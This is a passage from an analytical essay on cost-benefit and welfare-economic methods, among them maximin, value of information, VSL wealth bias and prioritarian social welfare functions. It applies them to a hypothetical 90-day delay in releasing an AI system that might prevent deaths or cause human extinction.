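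Maximin is better suited to the choice between building the system and never building it. If it were never built, about 310,000 more Americans would die each year, and it would take more than a thousand years for those deaths to equal the current US population. But never building it isn't safe if a pandemic that AI could have stopped might also end humanity. Sunstein recognises a similar difficulty with "miracles", technologies that might bring enormous benefits with an unknown probability. Maximin leaves out those benefits because it compares options only by their worst outcomes.

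Under a related rule, minimax regret, the agency chooses the option whose worst possible mistake loses the fewest lives. Waiting would lose 76,000 lives if it achieved nothing, while refusing to wait would lose 1.63 million if expert C is right, so the agency would wait. It would do so whenever the highest estimate it takes seriously is more than about 0.044 points, twice the break-even figure. This rule avoids maximin's odd result. But the agency can apply it without probabilities only because it has already decided which estimates to take seriously, which is a crude judgement about probability.

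### The EPA's decision to stop pricing health benefits

Another response to uncertainty is to leave the number out. On 15 January 2026, the EPA published a rule on emissions from new combustion turbines, which many power plants use. The agency said it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone while it considered other techniques, because its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". Arnold & Porter's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026) explains that the EPA would still estimate the change in emissions. E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* reports that the agency had put the health benefits of its 2024 proposal at up to $670 million but gave no figure for the final rule.

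The agency still put dollar values on the costs. EPA (2026) estimated that the rule would save turbine operators $34 million to $87 million, discounted at 3%. The estimate depends on the assumption that companies will build two to four large, efficient turbines of a particular type every five years. EPA also warned that gaps in the turbine data could be a notable source of uncertainty.

Hubbell and Krupnick, writing for the research institute Resources for the Future, call this unbalanced. Hubbell once led the EPA team that built the agency's software for estimating health benefits, which gives ranges as well as single figures. They argue that independent scientific panels have repeatedly found that fine particles cause early deaths, and that the EPA has reported the uncertainty in its benefits for decades. The costs are uncertain too, partly because companies often find cheaper ways to comply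 than regulators expect, but the EPA kept estimating them in dollars. They say that leaving out only the benefits biases the agency towards weak rules.

Their argument is convincing, because a wide range gives a decision-maker more information than a blank, which counts as zero in a comparison of dollar totals. The decision also disappointed some people who wanted the methods to change, including Dudley, a regulation scholar at George Washington University, who criticised the rule for failing to reform how the agency calculates benefits (The Regulatory Review, *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits*, 2026). In May the head of the EPA, Lee Zeldin, told Congress that the agency was developing a more precise method and hoped to have its science advisers' support (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Crafting New Way to Tally Health Benefit Costs, Zeldin Says*, 2026).

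The evidence on fine particles is far better than that on either side of the AI comparison. An agency that applied the EPA's standard to the 90-day wait could get any result it wanted by choosing which side was too uncertain to price. If the system would raise US output by 1%, as assumed in the table, the wait costs $76 billion in lost output.

| What the agency leaves unpriced | What remains | Result |
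|---|---|---|
| Extinction | $1.1 trillion in deaths from delay, plus lost output | The wait always fails |
| Deaths that AI might prevent | Lost output against extinction | The wait passes if it cuts the risk by 0.0016 points |
| Both | Lost output only | The wait always fails |

The last row treats both kinds of death alike, but it is less neutral than it may look. Money is the easiest thing to measure, so the agency would end up deciding between two sets of deaths on the basis of three months of output. Weitzman drew nearly the opposite conclusion from this kind of ignorance. He objected to the idea that small and imprecise probabilities "should be set precisely to 0", because the less people know about an extreme outcome, the more it can matter.

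### The value of waiting for information

An agency with poor information can try to get better information before it decides how to act. In Circular A-4, OMB allows agencies to treat postponing a decision as one of their options. OMB also mentions "real options" methods, which put a value on keeping a choice open when some of the consequences are irreversible. The idea goes back to the 1970s, when the economists Arrow, Fisher and Henry showed that someone who can learn more before taking an irreversible step may do better to wait, even if the step looks worthwhile on average today.

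If the agency gives the three experts equal weight, its best choice is to wait, which saves an expected 500,000 American lives. Suppose a study could show which expert was right before the agency had to decide. The agency would then wait only if expert C was right, which would avoid the losses from waiting in the other two cases and raise the expected saving to about 545,000 lives. The information is worth about 44,000 lives, or $630 billion at HHS's VSL. No real study would be so conclusive, but even one that removed a small part of the uncertainty could be worth billions of dollars.

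The wait can also produce information, but it saves lives only if people use the time to test the system and can act on the results. Suppose the system has a 1% chance of being fatal, and developers can fix any fatal flaw they discover. The tests then have to catch at least 2.2% of such flaws to justify the wait. False alarms raise the required detection rate. If one in ten safe systems fails the tests and each failure leads to another year of delay, the tests have to catch about 3% of fatal flaws. If half of safe systems fail, the tests have to catch almost 7%.

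Patients who die during the wait can't be brought back either, so both choices have irreversible consequences. Weitzman describes a similar dilemma for climate policy, where greenhouse gas emissions and clean energy investments are both hard to reverse. In the AI example, about 840 Americans die each day of the wait, and the agency can end it on any day if the tests go well. A fatal release kills all 342 million Americans and leaves nobody to correct the mistake. This difference favours waiting at first, but the advantage shrinks as the tests reveal less new information.

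*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2024) studies how quickly society should adopt a technology that raises productivity but might be harmful. In the model, businesses in many sectors can switch to the new technology, but some can't switch back if it proves dangerous. The longer people go without seeing a disaster, the more confident they become that the technology is safe. The best policy is usually to adopt it slowly at first and then speed up. Businesses left to themselves adopt it too fast because they don't bear all of the harm.

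Their most surprising result is that faster improvement in a technology can justify adopting it more slowly. This happens when the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. Faster improvement then increases both the future gains and the future damage, so it becomes more important to learn whether the technology is safe before depending on it. In this model, AI's great promise can therefore be a reason to wait, although people who favour speed often cite it as a reason against any delay.

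The model fits the 90-day rule imperfectly. It assumes that people survive a disaster and can change course, and it measures benefits as output, not as patients saved. Years without a disaster are also weak evidence about a new system that is much more capable than earlier ones. If a company could safely let its testers see everything, three months of deliberate tests might reveal more than years of ordinary use of weaker systems.

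Acemoglu and Lensman also find that treating every sector alike usually isn't enough, which suggests a better version of the rule. Suppose 80% of the deaths the system would prevent depend on medical research, and a few supervised laboratories could use it for that from the first day. Waiting would then lead to about 15,000 deaths instead of 76,000, and the break-even cut would fall to 0.0044 points. The exception makes sense only if those laboratories can keep the system contained, because extinction would kill just as many people if it started there.

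## Replacing willingness to pay with a measure of well-being

Even if an agency knew exactly how far a 90-day wait would cut the risk of extinction, it would still have to decide how much weight to give each person's loss. The VSL bases that weight on what people would pay, and richer people can pay more. The woman with $1.5 million in lifetime wealth has a VSL of $14.1 million, while a man with the same utility function but only $150,000 has a VSL of about $1.06 million. Removing the same small risk therefore counts about 13 times as much for her as for him, although each could lose a whole life. Many welfare economists think governments should instead estimate how much a policy would change each person's well-being, and then decide openly how to combine the gains and losses.

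### The bias towards the rich

US agencies avoid most of this bias among Americans by using one average VSL for everyone. Adler, Hammitt and Treich note in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (2013) that resistance to pricing lives by wealth blocked a higher VSL for airline passengers, even though the passengers would have both paid for the rule and benefited from it.

Comparisons between countries have been more controversial. In 1995 a report from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) suggested setting each country's VSL in proportion to its income. Broome (2024), in *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, recounts how the governments of poor countries protested for months because an American life came out as worth about 20 Indian lives. The EPA's 2023 greenhouse gas estimates use the same scaling, so one Swiss life counts about as much as 20 Bangladeshi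 lives. The EPA says that its figures show what residents would pay and don't reflect the worth of their lives. Broome replies that the figures do determine how much each life counts once the agency adds them together to choose a policy.

Scaling VSLs by income would change the result for the 90-day rule if treatments reached rich countries first. Suppose the wait caused 76,000 deaths, all in the United States, while extinction would kill all 8.3 billion people. If every life counts equally, the wait breaks even when it cuts the risk of extinction by 0.0009 percentage points. If VSLs are proportional to income, it must cut the risk by six times as much, or 0.0056 percentage points, to break even.

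The EPA defends its figures with the benefit-cost test, which requires no comparison between one person's well-being and another's. Broome gives a counterexample. Dives, a rich man, dislikes seeing the hovel of Lazarus, who is poor. Dives would be willing to pay Lazarus enough that he would agree to move to a worse neighbourhood. Moving Lazarus therefore passes the test even if Dives never pays him, in which case Lazarus loses his home and Dives gains only a slightly better view.

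Hammitt (2020), in *Accounting for the Distribution of Benefits and Costs in Benefit–Cost Analysis*, argues that efficiency and fairness can't be cleanly separated, because the ranking of policies can change when analysts measure gains in another good, such as life-years, instead of money. He is responding to a common defence of willingness to pay, that analysts should measure efficiency and leave fairness to taxes and benefits. A simpler objection in the case of the 90-day rule is that taxes and benefits can't compensate a patient who died waiting.

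The test can even contradict itself when a policy transfers wealth. *The Right Numeraire or the Just Weights?* (Fleurbaey and Hammitt 2024) shows this with diagrams, and a numerical example shows it too. Suppose Ann has $1.5 million and is safe, while Bob has $6 million and a 10% risk of dying. Both have the log utility used earlier, and both would prefer Bob's position. Ann would pay up to $1.74 million for a policy that swaps their positions, and Bob would need only $540,000 in compensation, so the swap passes. A policy that then swaps them back also passes, because whoever ends up with the larger fortune can offer more for the change.

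Economists remain divided over the traditional method. The Center on Global Energy Policy cites one expert who calls it "thoroughly discredited" and others who call it "supported by standard economic theory", and adds that both views are arguably correct. Theory supports the method as a way to add up what people would pay, but that total is different from how much good a policy does.

### When the victims have names

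Broome (1978), in *Trying to Value a Life*, makes an older argument that applies even if everyone is equally rich. He assumes that the people who gain from a project actually compensate those who lose, and that nobody can leave money to heirs. No sum can then compensate a person for her own certain death, because she couldn't spend it, so a project that will kill a known person has an infinite cost. But people accept modest sums for small risks, so if a project will kill one unknown person in a million, those who gain may be able to compensate everyone at risk, until the victim is identified.

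Broome thinks a government that relies on willingness to pay takes unfair advantage of people's ignorance. Suppose it plans to close the only clinic that treats a rare and fatal disease. Its laboratory knows who has the disease but hasn't told them. Today everyone would accept a small payment for the closure, because each person has only a small chance of being ill. Tomorrow, when the results go out, the patients would refuse any payment. The closure kills the same people either way. The method also ranks a project that kills a thousand unknown people above one that kills a single named person.

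Many deaths from the 90-day wait are like those in the clinic, since doctors could already name some of the patients. With extinction, everyone knows who would die, but not whether it will happen. If the risk is 1%, releasing the system will probably kill nobody, so the government can't say in advance that it will owe somebody infinite compensation. Broome's argument is therefore stronger against a low price on deaths from delay than against a low price on extinction. But it doesn't show that the agency should release the system. He concludes that the test can't be used to judge any project that kills people, and that some of those projects may still be right.

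One reply is that people have good reason to accept some policies before they know who will lose. A vaccine that saves thousands of people and kills one improves everyone's chances, so rejecting it for the sake of the eventual victim would leave everyone in more danger. The economists Gould and Thaler point out that society's preferences before it knows who will be sick can conflict with its preferences afterwards, even if the number of patients is known all along. This reply works for a healthy person who faces a small risk from the wait and gains a larger cut in the risk of extinction, but not for a patient who already has a 50% chance of dying before the treatment arrives.

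The other reply is to ask how much society should spend to save a life, instead of asking about compensation. Broome's 2024 article shows that, if society ranks risks by expected utility and the people are alike, saving one unknown person is worth as much as saving one named person. An agency that applies $14.1 million to every expected death follows that rule, so its valuation doesn't favour the rich or depend on whether the people who would die can be named. But the agency is then making a social judgement about the value of a life, and it can't defend the figure as what the patients themselves would pay or accept.

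### Social welfare functions

Adler and colleagues compare the VSL with several social welfare functions. Let p now be a person's chance of surviving and u her well-being if she lives, and set the well-being of someone who dies at zero. A utilitarian adds up everyone's expected well-being:

Utilitarian welfare = sum of p × u

A prioritarian gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off. To do this, she applies a function g that rises more slowly as well-being increases. If g is the square root, raising someone's well-being from 0 to 25 adds 5 to the total, while raising it from 75 to 100 adds only 1.3. The prioritarian can apply g to each person's prospects or to each possible outcome:

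Prioritarian welfare by prospects = sum of g(p × u)

Prioritarian welfare by outcomes = sum of p × g(u)

Judging by prospects, which economists call the ex ante approach, means asking how good each person's expected future is before anyone knows what will happen. Judging by outcomes, the ex post approach, means asking how good each possible result would be once it had happened, and then averaging.

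A small increase in someone's chance of survival adds u to utilitarian welfare, g′(p × u) × u to prioritarian welfare by prospects, and g(u) to prioritarian welfare by outcomes if g(0) is zero. The VSL rises so steeply with wealth because it is divided by the value of an extra dollar, and none of these three measures is. The table shows how much a small cut in the woman's risk counts compared with the same cut for the man who has a tenth of her wealth, when both are otherwise safe.

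| Measure | Her safety relative to his |
|---|---|
| Individual VSL | 13 |
| Utilitarian | 1.3 |
| Prioritarian, square root | 1.15 |
| Prioritarian by prospects, logarithm | 1 |
| Prioritarian by prospects, −1 ÷ well-being | 0.76 |

Utilitarianism gives slightly more weight to the woman's safety because her greater wealth makes her life somewhat better. A prioritarian also gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, which favors the poorer man. If that extra weight is large enough, his safety counts for more than hers.

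The measures also differ in how they treat sick people. Someone with a 50% chance of dying has twice the VSL of a safe person with the same wealth. If a prioritarian judges by prospects and uses the square root, a small reduction in the sick person's risk counts 1.4 times as much as the same reduction for the safe person. Utilitarians, and prioritarians who judge by outcomes, value the two reductions equally.

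### A coin toss for two lives

An example with two people shows the difference between prospects and outcomes. Each person has a well-being of 100 if alive and 0 if dead. In one case, a coin toss decides whether both live or both die. In the other, one identifiable person dies for certain. Each case has one expected death. The table uses the square root for g and adds two more functions that evaluate outcomes.

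| Social welfare function | Coin toss for both | Certain death of one |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 100 | 100 |
| Prioritarian by prospects | 14.1 | 10 |
| Prioritarian by outcomes | 10 | 10 |
| Equal-level version | 50 | 25 |
| Square root of total well-being | 7.1 | 10 |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful. A prioritarian who judges by prospects chooses the coin toss, because it gives each person an even chance of surviving instead of leaving one with no chance. One who judges by outcomes is indifferent, because she values each life separately and adds up the values, so it doesn't matter whether the deaths occur together.

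The equal-level version, which Adler and colleagues take from Fleurbaey, values each outcome by the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it. When one person lives and the other dies, that level is only 25, so this version also favours the coin toss. Taking the square root of total well-being favours the certain death of one, since it treats the loss of the second person as worse than the loss of the first. Adler and colleagues prove that any function that rises more slowly as the total grows has the same effect. Like the benefit-cost test, the standard utilitarian and prioritarian functions give no general preference for avoiding catastrophes.

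Judged by people's prospects, a 1% chance of extinction is exactly as bad as a lottery that kills 1% of people, and less bad than the certain deaths of a known 1%. Judging by prospects therefore favours equal risks in the conflict that Keeney identified.

If every life is equally good and equally long, the utilitarian break-even cut for the 90-day rule is 0.022 percentage points. If all 76,000 deaths from delay occur among 152,000 patients with a 50% chance of dying, a prioritarian who judges by prospects requires a cut of 0.026 points. The equal-level version doubles the utilitarian figure to 0.044 points because scattered deaths leave some people dead while others live. Using the square root of total well-being halves the utilitarian figure to 0.011 points.

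Judging by outcomes can also lead an agency to reject something everyone would choose. Suppose releasing an AI system has a 50% chance of killing everyone and a 50% chance of raising the value of each person's life from 100 to 250. Everyone's expected well-being rises from 100 to 125, but average prioritarian welfare, judged by outcomes, falls from 10 to 7.9. Defenders of judging by prospects see this as overruling people about their own lives. Defenders of judging by outcomes can say that no one will ever experience a well-being of 125, since either everyone dies or everyone gets a life worth 250. This disagreement matters more for a large gamble like this than for the 90-day wait.

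Broome would keep fairness out of the function and weigh it separately against how much good each option does. He accepts the economist Diamond's 1967 point that if a government can save either a named person or one unknown person, fairness favours saving the named one, because the remaining risk is then spread over everyone. Extinction gives some support to treating fairness separately, because its perfect equality does not make it any better.

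### Who counts as worse off?

A prioritarian also has to decide which people are worse off. Bostrom argues that giving them priority favours launching superintelligence earlier, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if it goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. The old and sick are also less able to wait. Poor countries have younger populations, but he argues that their people still have fewer years left on average, so he expects priority for the poor to also favour an earlier launch. That depends on poor people receiving the benefits about as soon as everyone else.

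Bostrom's argument works best if "worse off" means having fewer years left. He rejects ranking people by the years they have already lived. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30, but a single dose of a drug would let one of them live to 50. Bostrom finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim to it just for having lived fewer years.

Bostrom finds it more plausible to look at the total length of each life. He expects people of about 80 to have the shortest total lives in rich countries, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress and the very oldest have already lived longer than most people will. So this measure also gives more weight to older people and favours an earlier launch. In poor countries, where many infants die, he says the effect is unclear. The "full cup" view, which he rejects, gives more weight to the young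 and favours waiting.

These total lifespans are prospects, and the priority reverses if a prioritarian judges whole lives by their outcomes instead. A 10-year-old who dies in an extinction has lived only 10 years, while an 80-year-old who dies during the wait has lived 80, so the prioritarian will think the child is much worse off. This doesn't conflict with Bostrom's drug example, because in that example both completed lives would last 30 years without the drug and 50 with it.

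Adler and colleagues' formulas cover a single period, but they extend to age if u is the number of years a person lives. The table shows how much preventing a death at each age counts compared with preventing one at 40, and the resulting break-even cut for the 90-day rule. The figures are based on the life table for 2024, with all years equally good and no discounting. Both kinds of priority use the square root.

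| Age at death | Utilitarian | Priority to fewer years left | Priority to shorter completed lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 1.9 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 40 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 70 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| 85 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Break-even cut (points) | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.007 |

The utilitarian column is the same as counting life-years. Giving priority to people with few years left makes the wait harder to justify, as Bostrom says, and giving priority to people who die young makes it slightly easier. A wait that cut the risk by 0.01 points would be justified under utilitarianism and under priority for people who die young, but not under priority for people with few years left. Replacing the square root in the third column with a logarithm makes everyone's safety count equally and returns the break-even cut to 0.022.

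Very long lives would make the difference smaller. If everyone who survived until the launch lived another 1,400 years, an 80-year-old who died waiting would lose 93% as much as a 40-year-old, even with priority for shorter completed lives.

### What agencies would need

To use a social welfare function, an agency would need a scale of well-being that allows comparisons between people. A prioritarian also needs to know how well off each person is overall, including where zero lies, because the weights depend on it. Life-satisfaction surveys are one possible source of such a scale, but Fleurbaey and Hammitt warn that two people with the same preferences and similar lives may give different scores because they use the scale differently. They also argue that every set of weights involves value judgements, since even treating all units of well-being equally is a controversial choice.

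The agency would also need more detailed data. For the 90-day rule, it can barely estimate how many people the system would save, and it would have to estimate their ages, incomes and survival chances as well.

Distributional weights are a more practical way to get similar results. The analyst keeps each person's willingness to pay but multiplies it by a weight:

Weight = social value of more well-being for this person × well-being she gains from an extra dollar

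A utilitarian who assumes log utility weights each person's dollars in inverse proportion to their wealth, so a dollar counts ten times as much for the man with $150,000 as for the woman with $1.5 million. This could change how the 90-day rule treats lost output. If the system would raise US output by 1% and everyone lost the same amount, the wait would cost each person about $220. Losing $220 is as bad for the woman as a 0.002-point increase in her risk of death. For the man, it is as bad as a 0.021-point increase, which is nearly as large as the 0.022-point risk from delayed treatment. The wait would therefore have to cut extinction risk by about 0.043 points to leave him no worse off. Richer people would probably bear more of the lost output, so his loss would be smaller.

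OMB's 2023 revision of Circular A-4 allowed weights for money but told agencies not to apply them to the VSL within the United States, where agencies already use one average VSL for everyone. Broome argues that equalising the price of life alone is inefficient because it distorts the choice between safety and everything else a person wants. He would choose weights that make a healthy year of life worth the same for everyone, and apply each person's weight to all of her gains and losses. Fleurbaey and Hammitt object that this is unfair to people with short life expectancies. Someone with little time left may be willing to give up a great deal for another year, so fixing the value of that year lowers the value assigned to everything else she cares about. Broome sees no reason why that willingness should make her years more valuable than other people's, and admits that a healthy year is only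 an approximate standard.

Although the Trump administration revoked the 2023 revision, the research has continued. *From Benefit–Cost Analysis to Social Welfare* (Ferranna, Hammitt and Robinson) sets out a practical way to move from one method to the other. *Ethics and Benefit–Cost Analysis* (Robinson, 2025) introduces a collection of papers, including work on the "social value of risk reductions" as an alternative to the VSL and a comparison of the two methods for the Covid-19 pandemic. *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective*, from the research group Washington Center for Equitable Growth, argues that many federal agencies could already use weights.

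Fleurbaey and Hammitt find that the main proposals all give more weight to worse-off people than unweighted analysis does. This is useful guidance for a rule that moves money from one income group to another, but less so for the 90-day wait, because an agency must first decide whether an 85-year-old with heart failure is worse off than a child who might die before adulthood.
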